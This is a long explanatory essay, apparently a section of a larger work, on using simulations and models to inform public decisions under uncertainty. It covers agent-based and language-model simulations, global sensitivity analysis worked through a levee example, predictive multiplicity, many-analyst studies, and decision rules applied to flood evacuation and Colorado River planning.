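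2. *Do not simulate populations without their participation.* Those affected should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, help check it, and be able to contest the interpretation before it informs a recommendation.
3. *Do not simulate without accountability.* The record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who checked it. The commissioner shouldn't control the validation, and people harmed by the decision need a formal way to challenge it.

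Developers would also publish a development and deployment report and keep it up to date. It would state who built the simulation and how, whom they consulted, how they validated it and why that was sufficient, who should interpret the outputs, and how earlier uses turned out.

The third precondition is the easiest to adopt, because it mostly requires an agency to write things down. The first has a drawback. If a stadium's planners leave out disabled visitors because they can't validate their behaviour, the plan may work only for people who can use stairs. It would be better to include disabled visitors, with their help, and label that part of the result as untested. Luo and colleagues also count any difference between the model and a community's own reports as the model's failure. That seems too strong for emergencies, since people may be wrong about what they would do in one. The graduation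 study would meet the second precondition only in part, because its design sessions mainly involved five staff members.

### The case for exploring

Even inaccurate simulations can be useful if people use them only to decide what to look at next. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to policies on AI in the media. Members of the public had suggested 31 actions against political manipulation, such as making news publishers disclose their use of AI. These can be combined in about two billion ($2^{31}$) ways, far more than any committee could discuss.

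Barnett and colleagues had a language model write short stories about the harm and rewrite them as if a given combination were in force. A second model, prompted to imitate ratings by the public, scored how much less harmful each story had become. A search program then bred the best combinations over many rounds, using the score

$$F=\alpha M-\beta C+\gamma D,$$

where $M$ is the reduction in perceived harm, $C$ the cost as judged by the researchers themselves, and $D$ the public's support for the actions. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are for the policymaker to choose. With equal weights the program proposed one or two actions. When only harm counted it proposed eleven on average, often including some that the researchers considered illegal or impossible. Two-thirds of the proposed combinations appeared only once.

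On 18 stories, the model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.79 for the severity of a harm and 0.71 for how many people it affects. In an earlier, larger set, people had barely agreed with each other. A more fundamental limit is that the language model that rewrites the story decides whether the policy works in it, so $M$ measures how much better things sound, not whether the policy would reduce harm. Barnett and colleagues say they measure perceived harm and that the outputs are only a starting point.

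This may be good enough for a starting point. A useless combination on the program's list wastes an hour of the committee's time, but leaving out a good one is worse because nobody notices the omission, so the committee should also add its own options. Luo and colleagues also warn that a provisional result could enter the policy record and later readers could treat it as established. Removing the numbers from the list before the committee sees it would help prevent this.

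In Ma and colleagues' simulated evacuation of a public square, 89.5% of the agents who knew of a usable exit got out, compared with about 1% of the rest. No city should use these figures to predict deaths, but they are a reason to ask visitors whether they know where the exits are.

### A check that an agency can run

In an invented example, a town wants to know how many riverside households would leave within an hour of a flood warning at night. It has records of two daytime evacuations, in which 62% and 58% left in time.

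1. *Declare the configurations.* Before running anything, the town lists two models, three persona formats, two amounts of personal information and two designs for memory, which makes 24 configurations. It lodges the list with someone outside the project, along with the number of runs for each.
2. *Report all of them.* Three configurations produce refusals or nonsense, and the report includes them as failures. Cummins recommends a chart that shows every result in order, so that readers can see the whole spread.
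3. *Compare with human data.* The town keeps the configurations that come within five points of the first evacuation, then tests those on the second. Nine pass both.
4. *Run every survivor on the new case.* For the night-time flood, the nine give answers between 31% and 78%.

The town can't plan its buses around such a wide range. If all nine results had been about 60%, the case for using that number would be stronger but still weak, because language models learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistake. Ye and colleagues argue that the audit should be strictest when a simulation will guide policy, and here there are no human data for the case that matters. The town may therefore use the simulation only to find questions to investigate.

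In seven of the nine configurations, many agents stay home to wait for a relative who works nights. To find out whether real residents would do this, the town sends someone to ask 200 riverside households whether anyone there works nights and, if so, what the others would do if the warning came before that person got home.

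## Measuring how far the answer depends on each assumption

The town's nine simulations of a night-time flood warning gave answers from 31% to 78%. This range shows that the choices behind the simulations matter, but not which matters most. Sensitivity analysis can identify the most important choice by measuring how much of the spread comes from each one. The method works the same way for a flood model with disputed assumptions, where the arithmetic is easier to follow.

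### Changing one assumption at a time

In an invented example, a model gives a 2% chance that a river will flow over its levee this winter. Critics dispute two of the model's assumptions. If heavy rain is more common than the training data imply (A), the chance is 2.5 times as high. If the ground is wetter than the gauges show (B), it is 1.5 times as high.

The usual test is to change one of the modeller's preferred assumptions at a time, resetting each before changing the next. Changing assumption A alone raises the chance from 2% to 5%, and changing B alone raises it to 3%. An official who adds the two increases to the original 2% gets 6%. But if both critics are right, the chance is 2% × 2.5 × 1.5 = 7.5%, and nobody has run the model with both changes.

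The official's sum is too low because the assumptions *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. Wet ground adds 1 point to the chance if the model is right about rain, but 2.5 points if it is wrong. The error is small here, but testing assumptions one at a time can miss the whole effect. Suppose a pumping station keeps a district dry as long as it has either mains power or its backup generator. An analyst who switches off only the mains in the model sees no flood, and she sees none when she switches off only the generator. She would rate both failures as harmless, although the district floods whenever a storm takes out both power sources.

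Changing ten yes-or-no assumptions one at a time tests only 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations, and all 11 differ from the modeller's preferred settings in at most one assumption. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues write in *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* that such local tests are appropriate only in very specific circumstances. Local tests are still the most common kind in almost every discipline, according to *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024).

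### Dividing up the variance

*Global sensitivity analysis* changes all the assumptions together, across the whole range that each might take. The most common version, which the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' set out in 1993, divides up the output's *variance*, the average squared distance from its mean. If $Y$ is the output and $X_i$ is one assumption, the *first-order index* is

$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(E[Y\mid X_i])}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

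To calculate the index for $X_i$, the analyst fixes $X_i$ at one value, averages the output over all the other assumptions, and repeats this for every value of $X_i$. The index is the variance of those averages as a share of the output's total variance. It is also the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of $X_i$.

The *total-effect index* adds every interaction that involves $X_i$:

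$$S_{Ti}=\frac{E[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X_{\sim i})]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

where $X_{\sim i}$ means all the assumptions except $X_i$. This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone settled everything else. If it is zero, the analyst can leave $X_i$ at any value in its range without affecting the output.

In the levee example, suppose that each assumption is as likely to be true as false, and that the two are independent. Each of the four results then has a probability of one quarter.

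| Is heavy rain more common? (A) | Is the ground wetter? (B) | Chance of overtopping |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2% |
| No | Yes | 3% |
| Yes | No | 5% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% |

The mean, in percentage points, is

$$E[Y]=\frac{2+3+5+7.5}{4}=4.375,$$

and the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\frac{(-2.375)^2+(-1.375)^2+0.625^2+3.125^2}{4}\approx 4.422.$$

For A, the average result is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 if A is false and (5 + 7.5)/2 = 6.25 if it is true. Both averages are 1.875 from the mean, so

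$$S_A=\frac{1.875^2}{4.422}\approx\frac{3.516}{4.422}\approx 0.80.$$

For B, the averages are (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 and (3 + 7.5)/2 = 5.25. Both are 0.875 from the mean, so

$$S_B=\frac{0.875^2}{4.422}\approx\frac{0.766}{4.422}\approx 0.17.$$

What remains is the interaction:

$$\frac{4.422-3.516-0.766}{4.422}\approx 0.03.$$

So A explains about 80% of the variance, B about 17%, and their interaction about 3%. 

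The total-effect index for A is based on the variance A causes when B is known. If B is false, the result is 2% or 5%, with a variance of 1.5² = 2.25. If B is true, it is 3% or 7.5%, with a variance of 2.25² ≈ 5.06. Dividing the average of these variances, about 3.66, by the total variance gives $S_{TA}\approx 0.83$. The same method gives $S_{TB}\approx 0.20$. The two indices add up to slightly more than 1 because both include the interaction between A and B.

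If the agency has money for only one study, it should usually study the rain. Finding out whether A is true would cut the variance from 4.4 to 0.9 on average, while finding out whether B is true would cut it only to 3.7. The agency might still choose to study the ground if a few new gauges could settle B in a month and settling A would take decades of records. The shares also don't show whether anyone should act differently at 2% than at 7.5%, because that depends on the costs.

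### Changing the ranges and weights

The shares depend on the numbers the analyst chose for the multipliers and probabilities. The table below shows the shares recalculated with one number changed each time.

| Change | Mean | A | B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Wetter ground multiplies the chance by 3, not 1.5 | 7.0% | 38% | 52% | 10% |
| A is 10% likely to be true | 2.9% | 77% | 20% | 3% |
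| A is 90% likely to be true | 5.9% | 47% | 51% | 2% |

The last two rows are less obvious than the others. An agency that is nearly sure that heavy rain is no more common than the model assumes should still worry mainly about rain, because the result would change so much if the agency were wrong. If it is nearly sure that heavy rain *is* more common, the ground becomes slightly more important, because wetter ground has a larger effect when rain is heavier.

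The interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. Each assumption multiplies the chance by a factor that doesn't depend on the other assumption, so if the analyst measures the logarithm of the chance, the interaction disappears, and A and B account for 84% and 16%.

The calculation treats A and B as unrelated, but a place with more heavy rain will probably have wetter ground. Suppose each is still 50% likely, but 80% of the time they are either both true or both false. The probability that both are true rises from 25% to 40%, and the variance rises from 4.4 to 6.3. The first-order indices become 0.91 for A and 0.63 for B. They add up to more than 1, so they can no longer be read as shares of the variance, because anyone who learns that the ground is wet also learns that heavy rain is probably more common. Razavi and colleagues warn that nearly all applications assume unrelated inputs,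 and that ignoring the relationships can bias or even falsify the results. Methods that allow for related inputs exist, but somebody has to estimate how strongly the inputs are related.

An analyst can work out four results by hand. With thirty inputs, she would draw thousands of combinations from their ranges, run the model on each, and estimate the indices from the results. If a single run takes hours, she can fit a faster approximation to a smaller number of runs and analyse that instead, but errors in the approximation can then make the indices wrong.

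### Retraining a learned model

A developer can apply the same method to a learned model by changing choices made before training. These include the *seed* (a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the model's starting values), the period the data covers, and the target.

The town's river model learned to predict the day's average level from records that begin in 1975. The developer could retrain it on recent years only, or retrain it to predict the day's peak level, using several random seeds each time, and have every version forecast the same storm. Suppose this gives the results below, and changing the seed moves each forecast up or down by 0.1 metres.

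| Training data | Target | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All years | Day's average | 5.4 m |
| All years | Day's peak | 6.0 m |
| Recent years | Day's average | 5.6 m |
| Recent years | Day's peak | 6.6 m |

The target accounts for 73% of the variance and the period for 18%. The seed and the interaction between target and period contribute equally to the remaining 9%. The 73% arises because some versions predict the peak and others the average, so it should not be reported as uncertainty about the river. The town needs to know the peak, so it should drop the versions that predict the average. The period then accounts for 90% of the remaining variance and the seed for 10%, and the useful question is why recent years give a higher forecast.

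The seed makes little difference in this example, but it can change the result in individual cases. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) uses the term *predictive multiplicity* to mean that a prediction problem admits competing models that give conflicting predictions. In a well-known dataset on reoffending, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

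In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) studied how much diagnoses from medical images depend on an arbitrary choice in training. For each pairing of a dataset with a type of neural network, they trained 50 versions that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. In the main experiments, 998 of the 1,000 models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best version of the same network on the same dataset. Yet the diagnosis depended on the version in 1.2% of cases for one network on blood cells, and in 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

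The 50% figure includes every case in which even one of the 50 versions disagrees with the rest. If each version has a 2% chance of giving an unusual answer on an image, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 will, although any two will nearly always agree. Versions described as "statistically indistinguishable" may also differ in accuracy. The ultrasound versions of one network differed by up to 16%, and a larger test set might have shown that some really were worse.

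Measuring instability is still useful because unstable cases are more often wrong. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running several versions of the model, automating the cases on which they agree, and sending the rest to a doctor. This won't catch every error, because on some images all 50 versions agreed on the same wrong diagnosis, and a person who sees only their agreement would have no reason to look again. A better model also helps. On the ultrasounds, a larger network raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of stable cases by 12.8 points.

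Comparing only models' yes-or-no predictions can hide disagreement about the risk. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) illustrates this with two models that make the same yes-or-no predictions for everyone, although one puts the risk in a particular case at 9.3% and the other at 40%. An agency that plans around probabilities should compare the models' probabilities directly.

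### Many analysts, one question

People who build models also make choices they never write down as assumptions. Researchers can measure the effect of these choices by giving many teams the same data and the same question, then comparing their answers.

For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams submitted 1,253 usable estimates. Slightly more than half were not significantly different from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, and 17% were significantly positive. The teams drew 89 conclusions, rejecting the hypothesis in 54, supporting it in 23 and calling it untestable with these data in 12. Breznau and colleagues then coded the teams' decisions and used the 107 most common ones, including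 some characteristics of the researchers, to try to explain the differences, but 95.2% of the variance in the estimates remained unexplained.

Interactions between choices may account for much of the unexplained variance. Saltelli, Lachi and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis Unveils the Hidden Universe of Uncertainty in Multiverse Studies*, rebuilt Breznau and colleagues' study as a computer simulation with 14 choices and about 2.7 million possible models, then sampled from them. The choice of countries alone explained about 23% of the variance, and the choice of policy question about 7%. The other 70% came from interactions, including 52% from combinations of three or more choices. Breznau and colleagues had also tested pairs of choices and explained no more of the variance, but they had too few teams to test many pairs at once or to test larger combinations.

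The simulation doesn't fully explain what the teams did, since its estimates ran from about −2 to 4 while theirs ran from −0.57 to 1.30. Saltelli and colleagues see the wider range as a sign that the teams explored too few combinations. The range could also be wider because the simulation included combinations that no team would defend. Mixing choices mechanically can't establish which explanation is right.

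Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams tested several hypotheses, because support for pensions differs from support for the unemployed. The town's two targets raise the same problem. Some of the variance comes from teams answering different questions, and no amount of evidence about immigration would remove that part.

Researchers also dispute whether the teams' politics influenced their choices. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reported that teams in favour of immigration found more positive effects than teams opposed to it, and that combinations of five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reply that the result depends on a coding error that excluded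 80 data points from four teams. When they corrected the error, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

The immigration question may be an unusually hard case. A larger project, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five researchers reanalyse the data for each. According to a research blog's summary, *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, but 74% reached the same conclusion and only 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. Most of the rest were inconclusive. An agency that needs only the direction of an effect can therefore worry less about differences between analyses than one that needs its size.

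According to UOC's *In social science research, the same data often leads to different conclusions*, all the reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34% of the studies. If five analysts each had an independent 74% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only 22% of the time. The disagreements therefore seem to cluster in certain studies, which is a good reason to have several people analyse the data behind an important decision.

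AI has made such exercises much cheaper, and easier to abuse. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets with four language models from 2025, and an AI auditor approved 3,303 of them. They gave some of the AI analysts a neutral prompt, told others that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and asked others to look for support for it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with the prompt that pushed hardest for support than with the most sceptical one. The audit narrowed this gap but didn't close it. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible made a modest difference.

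Bertran and colleagues also gave the AI analysts one human team's written method from an earlier study of football referees. The AI analysts could depart from it where they saw good reason, but their estimates still clustered around the team's original one. This is only one case, but it suggests that a detailed plan can remove much of the variation between analysts. Before relying on a flood model, a town could similarly give the written method to several independent analysts, human or AI, and see how much their forecasts differ.

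### Assumptions that nobody varied

In the levee example, the shares for A, B and their interaction add up to 100%, and they would even if the analyst had missed the most important assumption, because the calculation divides up only the variance among the cases she ran. Suppose an engineer later points out that the levee may have sunk since the last survey, and that this would make overtopping four times as likely. If the new assumption is given even odds, like the others, it explains 53% of the variance. A's share falls from 80% to 27%, although nothing about the rain has changed, and the highest result rises from 7.5% to 30%.

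Different analysts may notice different gaps. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a test in which AI analysts looked for choices that might change the findings of published papers. Of the 55 findings they identified as affected, 41 were each identified by only one analyst. Asking several analysts is therefore likely to reveal more problems than asking one, but some of what they find will be weak. A coauthor with medical expertise examined five alternative choices that one of the systems had rated as highly consequential. Two were probably less defensible than the original choice, and the other three only slightly qualified the papers' conclusions.

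### Ranges chosen for calm or alarm

An analyst can also choose ranges that make the risk look small or large. Suppose a developer who wants to build behind the levee hires a consultant, who assumes that heavier rain would multiply the chance by at most 1.2 and wetter ground by at most 1.1. The highest result is then 2.6%. A consultant hired by an opponent of the project uses factors of 5 and 2, and the highest result is 20%. Both consultants vary everything together and report their indices correctly, yet the index for A is similar in the two analyses, at 78% in the first and 73% in the second. The indices show which assumption matters most within the chosen ranges, but not how wide those ranges are, so a report that gives only the indices leaves out what the two sides disagree about.

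Reporting more analyses doesn't necessarily make a report more honest. Modrák (2026), in *Multiverse analysis, abdication of responsibility and manufacturing of doubt*, criticises running one study under many combinations of choices and reporting all the results. Researchers can use this practice to avoid saying which analysis they believe, and opponents of a finding can add poor analyses until the evidence looks inconclusive. His evidence that opponents do this is anecdotal and concerns COVID-19 precautions. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* cites work on a similar tactic, in which people have used conflicting results to delay action on climate change.

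Modrák proposes judging a set of analyses by the worst one in it, and treating a very large set as a weakness. For a flood model, "worst" should mean the least defensible analysis, not the one with the most alarming result. Otherwise the agency could use the rule as an excuse to discard the 7.5% result. Applied strictly, the rule could also reject a good set because of one careless analysis, so it seems fairer to remove that analysis, explain why, and recalculate.

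The agency can limit the choice of ranges by asking both sides, before anyone runs the model, for their ranges and a reason for each end. For the wetness of the ground, a good reason might be a comparison of gauge readings with soil samples from the same fields. The agency then runs the analysis once with each side's ranges and publishes both sets of results, with the lowest and highest chance next to the shares. In the levee dispute, rain would matter most in both sets. The developer and the opponent could then agree to pay for a better study of heavy rain, even though one expects it to show a chance of 2.6% and the other expects 20%.

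## Choosing an action while the dispute is open

A better study of heavy rain could take years, and the river may come over the levee before the study is done. The agency has to act while people still disagree about the model, so it needs to know whether any credible version of the disputed assumptions would make a different action better.

Suppose that evacuating the district behind the levee for the winter costs $4 million, and that it avoids a loss of $100 million if the river overtops the levee. If the chance of overtopping is $p$, waiting has an expected cost of $100p$ million dollars. Evacuating is therefore better when

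$$100p>4,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>4\%.$$

This 4% is the *decision threshold*, the predicted probability at which the better action changes. The model's estimate is 2%, but its critics say that heavy rain is more common (A) and the ground wetter (B) than the model assumes. The table uses the four probabilities from the earlier example, with costs in millions of dollars. *Regret* is how much worse an action is than the best action under the same assumption.

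| A true? | B true? | Chance | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of evacuating | Regret of waiting | Regret of evacuating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2% | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| No | Yes | 3% | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 5% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% | 7.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 0 |

Evacuating is better if A is true and waiting is better if A is false. Once the agency knows about the rain, nothing it could learn about the ground would change its choice.

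The agency doesn't know about the rain, but it can work out how confident in A it would need to be. Let $a$ be its credence in A and $b$ its credence in B, and treat the two as independent. The expected cost of waiting is

$$(1-a)(2+b)+a(5+2.5b)=2+b+a(3+1.5b).$$

Setting this equal to 4 gives the *switching weight*, the credence in A at which the better action changes:

$$a^{*}=\frac{2-b}{3+1.5b}.$$

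If B is as likely true as false, the agency should evacuate only once its credence in A passes $a^{*}=1.5/3.75=40\%$. This threshold rises to two thirds if the agency knows that B is false and falls to 22% if it knows that B is true.

Knowing the switching weight can leave experts with much less to settle. A hydrologist who gives A a 50% chance and a critic who gives it 90% disagree about the rain, but both should want to evacuate because both estimates are above the switching weight of 40%. Officials only need to ask each expert whether their estimate is above or below that weight.

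If evacuating cost much more or much less, the dispute about rain wouldn't affect the decision. Waiting would be better in all four rows at $10 million, and evacuating would be better in all four at $1 million. People who seem to be arguing about rain may also be disagreeing about how bad a flood would be. Someone who values the loss at $200 million, for example, has a threshold of 2% and so has no reason to prefer waiting in any row.

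### Expected cost, regret and the worst case

The agency could weight the four cases by how likely it thinks each one is and choose the action with the lower expected cost. At even odds for A and B, waiting costs $4.375 million and evacuating costs $4 million, so the agency would evacuate. This rule uses everything the agency believes, and critics can challenge the weights one at a time. But the weights are what people dispute. An official who wants to wait can get that result by lowering the credence in A from 50% to 35%. This is easier to spot if the agency has published the weight at which the decision switches. The rule also treats one loss of $100 million as no worse than a hundred losses of $1 million, although the single loss might bankrupt a small town. Some utilities scale up their largest losses for this reason.

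Another rule is to choose the action with the smallest maximum regret. Waiting could turn out up to $3.5 million worse than evacuating, while evacuating could turn out at most $2 million worse than waiting, so the agency evacuates. The rule needs no probabilities, and it counts the cost of needless precaution as well as the cost of a flood.

The rule's weakness is that its answer depends on which cases and options are listed. If evacuating cost $6 million, the rule would favour waiting, because waiting's largest regret would be $1.5 million, compared with $4 million for evacuating. If the agency added a case for the engineer's suggestion that the levee has sunk, which could raise the chance of overtopping to 30%, waiting's largest regret would rise to $24 million. The rule would then favour evacuating, even if the engineer thinks a sunken levee very unlikely.

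Adding an option can have an equally odd effect. Suppose that evacuating costs the original $4 million, and a contractor offers a temporary barrier that works in light rain but may collapse in heavy rain. Its expected costs in the four rows are $0.4, $3, $5.5 and $8 million. The barrier's largest regret is $4 million, too high for the agency to choose it. But the barrier raises evacuating's largest regret to $3.6 million, because evacuating costs that much more than the barrier in the first row. Waiting's largest regret is only $3.5 million, so the agency switches from evacuating to waiting, even though it won't build the barrier.

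Under a worst-case rule, the agency compares the worst result of each action, $7.5 million for waiting and $4 million for evacuating, and evacuates. This is reasonable when the harm is irreversible and precaution is cheap. The drawback is how much the agency would spend on evacuating. If only the cost of evacuating rose, an agency minimising expected cost at even odds would stop evacuating at $4.375 million, and one minimising maximum regret would stop at $4.75 million. An agency following the worst-case rule would keep evacuating up to $7.5 million, however unlikely the last row was.

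### Precaution and false alarms

Even a sensible rule produces many false alarms. If the agency evacuates whenever the chance of a flood is 4%, on average 24 of every 25 evacuations will be unnecessary. The 25 evacuations cost $100 million and avoid a loss of $100 million, so 4% is the break-even point. If the critics are right about both rain and ground, 37 of every 40 evacuations will still be unnecessary.

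Residents may then stay at home the next time. Suppose the evacuation still costs $4 million but avoids only $60 million of the loss because many people ignore the order. The threshold rises to 4/60, or about 6.7%, and evacuating is better only if A and B are both true. A calculation for a single winter leaves out this effect on later winters.

An agency can be cautious by making pessimistic assumptions in its forecast or by acting at a lower probability of harm. US courts have limited the first approach. In 2021 the National Marine Fisheries Service wrote a legally required opinion on whether lobster fishing was likely to jeopardise the North Atlantic right whale, a protected species. Penobscot Bay Pilot's *Federal Court of Appeals rules in favor of Maine lobstermen* quotes the lobster industry's complaint that the Service relied on worst-case scenarios to demand a 98% cut in the risk to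 whales. In June 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for the industry. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *The Endangered Species Act and the Precautionary Principle*, the court held that the duty to use the best available data prevents the Service from making speculative worst-case assumptions.

*Turning Tides*, a law-journal article, objects that the ruling stops the Service from using predictive models to assess the danger to a species. The objection has some force, because the data on a rare whale may be too thin to support any best estimate, and then either the whales or the lobstermen must bear the risk of a wrong decision. But keeping caution out of the forecast has a good practical reason. If a modeller raises a forecast risk from 2% to 4% to be safe, and officials lower the threshold for acting from 4% to 2% for the same reason, they have counted the same caution twice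 and may not notice. A lower threshold is also easier for the people it burdens to see than an adjustment inside the forecast.

### Searching for where a plan fails

*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes a method that uses computation to make better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts start with a proposed plan instead of a forecast, simulate it in many possible futures, identify the conditions in which it fails, and use what they learn to improve it. If the levee agency will accept an expected cost of at most $4.5 million, waiting fails in the two rows where heavy rain is more common. The agency might therefore look for a plan that protects against heavy rain, such as waiting unless the autumn is very wet.

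The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the largest dams on the Colorado River, used this approach to plan for the years after 2026, when the current operating rules expire. The river supplies about 40 million people, and its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, fell to record lows in 2026. The bureau's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains why the agency didn't rely on a single estimate of risk. Scientists expect the river to get drier but disagree about how likely each future flow is, and the estimated risk depends heavily on which flows the modellers assume. Planners may overlook plausible disasters if the models assume too much water, or choose a plan that is "unnecessarily expensive or austere" if they assume too little.

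For the draft, the Bureau of Reclamation ran each plan through 1,200 simulations, combining 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels. It measured *robustness* as the share of simulations in which a plan met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. Below 3,490 feet, Glen Canyon Dam can't generate power and may not release water reliably. The results below, from the Bureau's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), cover 2027 to 2039. The cuts are in millions of acre-feet a year, include assumed reductions for Mexico, and fall mainly on Arizona, California and Nevada.

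| Plan | Largest planned cut | Lake Powell always above 3,500 feet | Lake Mead always above 975 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% |
| Supply Driven (cuts shared pro rata) | 2.1 | 35% | 81% |
| Preferred | 3.6 | 58% | 72% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% |

The plan that does best for Lake Mead fails to protect Lake Powell in most simulated futures. The Bureau's preferred plan isn't the most robust for either lake, but it leads to smaller average cuts than the two plans that protect Lake Powell best. The Bureau argues that this is an appropriate balance. The simulations show the losses under each plan, but they can't show whether a city's water supply should matter more than a dam's power.

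They also show that the choice of plan matters. *The value of sensitivity analysis* (Pianosi, Salwey and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking that the available decisions affect a model's output enough, compared with the other uncertain factors, for the model to help in choosing between them. For Lake Powell, the success rate ranges from 4% to 94% depending on the plan. In the driest futures, however, even the three most protective plans leave Lake Mead below 975 feet in at least about half of all months.

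The Bureau then used a machine-learning algorithm to find the river flows at which each plan fails. Under the preferred plan, Lake Powell is likely to drop below 3,500 feet at least once if the river's natural flow averages 10.1 million acre-feet a year or less over ten years. The figure is 8.1 million for Maximum Operational Flexibility and 12.5 million for the Supply Driven plan. People who disagree about the future climate can all use these figures, because they show which flows would make a plan fail without assuming how likely those flows are.

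People still rely on probability when they have to choose. The Bureau chose its futures to cover a wide range, not to match their likelihood, so the 58% in the table isn't a 58% chance of success, and adding more dry futures would lower it. Yet in its summary, the Bureau says a higher percentage means the lake is "more likely" to stay high enough. It also calls the preferred plan reasonably unlikely to fail before 2037, because no ten-year period on record has been as dry as 10.1 million acre-feet a year.

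The Ahr valley's hazard map similarly relied on a flow record. The driest ten years in the Colorado record averaged 11.8 million, but the Bureau expects 2017–2026 to average about 11.5 million, a new low. In *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* (2026), some experts told Aspen Journalism that the draft's cuts were too shallow under some scenarios and that its flow estimates didn't allow for future scarcity. Another group (Castle, Fleck and colleagues) praised the draft for showing the public how each policy might perform when future flow is unknown.

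### Between acting and waiting

An agency can often make a partial commitment. On 21 August 2026, the US Department of the Interior adopted the preferred plan for the Colorado River as a ten-year framework, but set detailed rules only for 2027 and 2028. According to KUNC's *Colorado is spared from mandatory cuts as feds finalize Colorado River rules* (2026), Arizona, California and Nevada will lose 1.25 million acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot is enough for about two average households). Arizona's water director wrote that deeper cuts would do "catastrophic harm" to the state's citizens.

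Short-term rules are easier to correct but harder for farms and cities to plan around. Utah's governor said he would like a longer-range plan, according to KSL's *Feds establish goal for Lake Powell elevations with finalized 2-year plan*. KSL also reports that officials will set the exact water releases in April 2027, when they know more about the winter's snow. Waiting makes sense there because the information will arrive anyway and the decision can be delayed until then.

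*Buying information.* The levee agency can calculate the most it should pay for a study. At even odds it would evacuate, at a cost of $4 million. If a study first told it whether A was true, it would wait when A was false, at an expected cost of $2.5 million, and evacuate when A was true. The average is

$$\tfrac12(2.5)+\tfrac12(4)=3.25,$$

so a perfect study of the rain is worth up to $0.75 million. The same calculation for the ground gives $0.25 million, and a study of both is worth no more than a study of the rain alone.

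*Acting reversibly.* Suppose that the autumn's rainfall will settle A by December. For $0.5 million, the agency can reserve buses and shelters now and decide then. The expected cost is $3.75 million, which beats evacuating immediately. But the river might rise before December. If A is true, the expected flood loss over the winter is $6.25 million, and a share $x$ of it falls before the answer arrives. The delay is worthwhile only if

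$$3.75+\tfrac12(6.25)x<4,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad x<8\%.$$

If a tenth of the winter's danger comes before December, the agency should evacuate at once.

*Combining models.* If two models give 2% and 7.5%, their average of 4.75% is high enough to justify an evacuation, although 2% alone would not be. The Bureau pooled possible futures instead of averaging them, which preserved the extreme cases. It drew its 400 sequences from four methods of projecting river flow because no single method was clearly best, according to Maven's Notebook's *A new lens on the Colorado River* (2025).

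*Setting a trigger for review.* The agency can also name an event that will prompt it to review the decision. The event should be something anyone can observe, such as 150 millimetres of rain in October. The agency should also name a person to check for it and specify the action that follows. The trigger needs to leave enough time to act. If evacuation buses take two days to arrive, a trigger set at a foot below the top of the levee comes too late.

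### What the decision record must show

The record should let someone who rejects the agency's assumptions work out whether they would also reject its decision. Here is one for the levee:

> On 12 October the agency decided to reserve buses and shelters but not to evacuate yet. The chance of overtopping this winter is 2% according to model version 3.2, but two hydrologists dispute its rainfall data and residents dispute its soil readings. If they are right, the chance could be as high as 7.5%. Evacuating is better above 4% if it costs $4 million and avoids a $100 million loss, an estimate that residents consider too low. The agency gives the hydrologists a 50% chance of being right and minimises expected cost. It rejected immediate evacuation because it expects only 5% of the winter's danger to fall before December. One member dissented because the 5% comes from the disputed model. The duty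 officer will order an evacuation if October's rain reaches 150 millimetres. Otherwise, the agency will decide again on 1 December.

The dissent may be the most useful part because it identifies a number that the decision depends on. If the true figure is above 8%, the agency has made the wrong choice.

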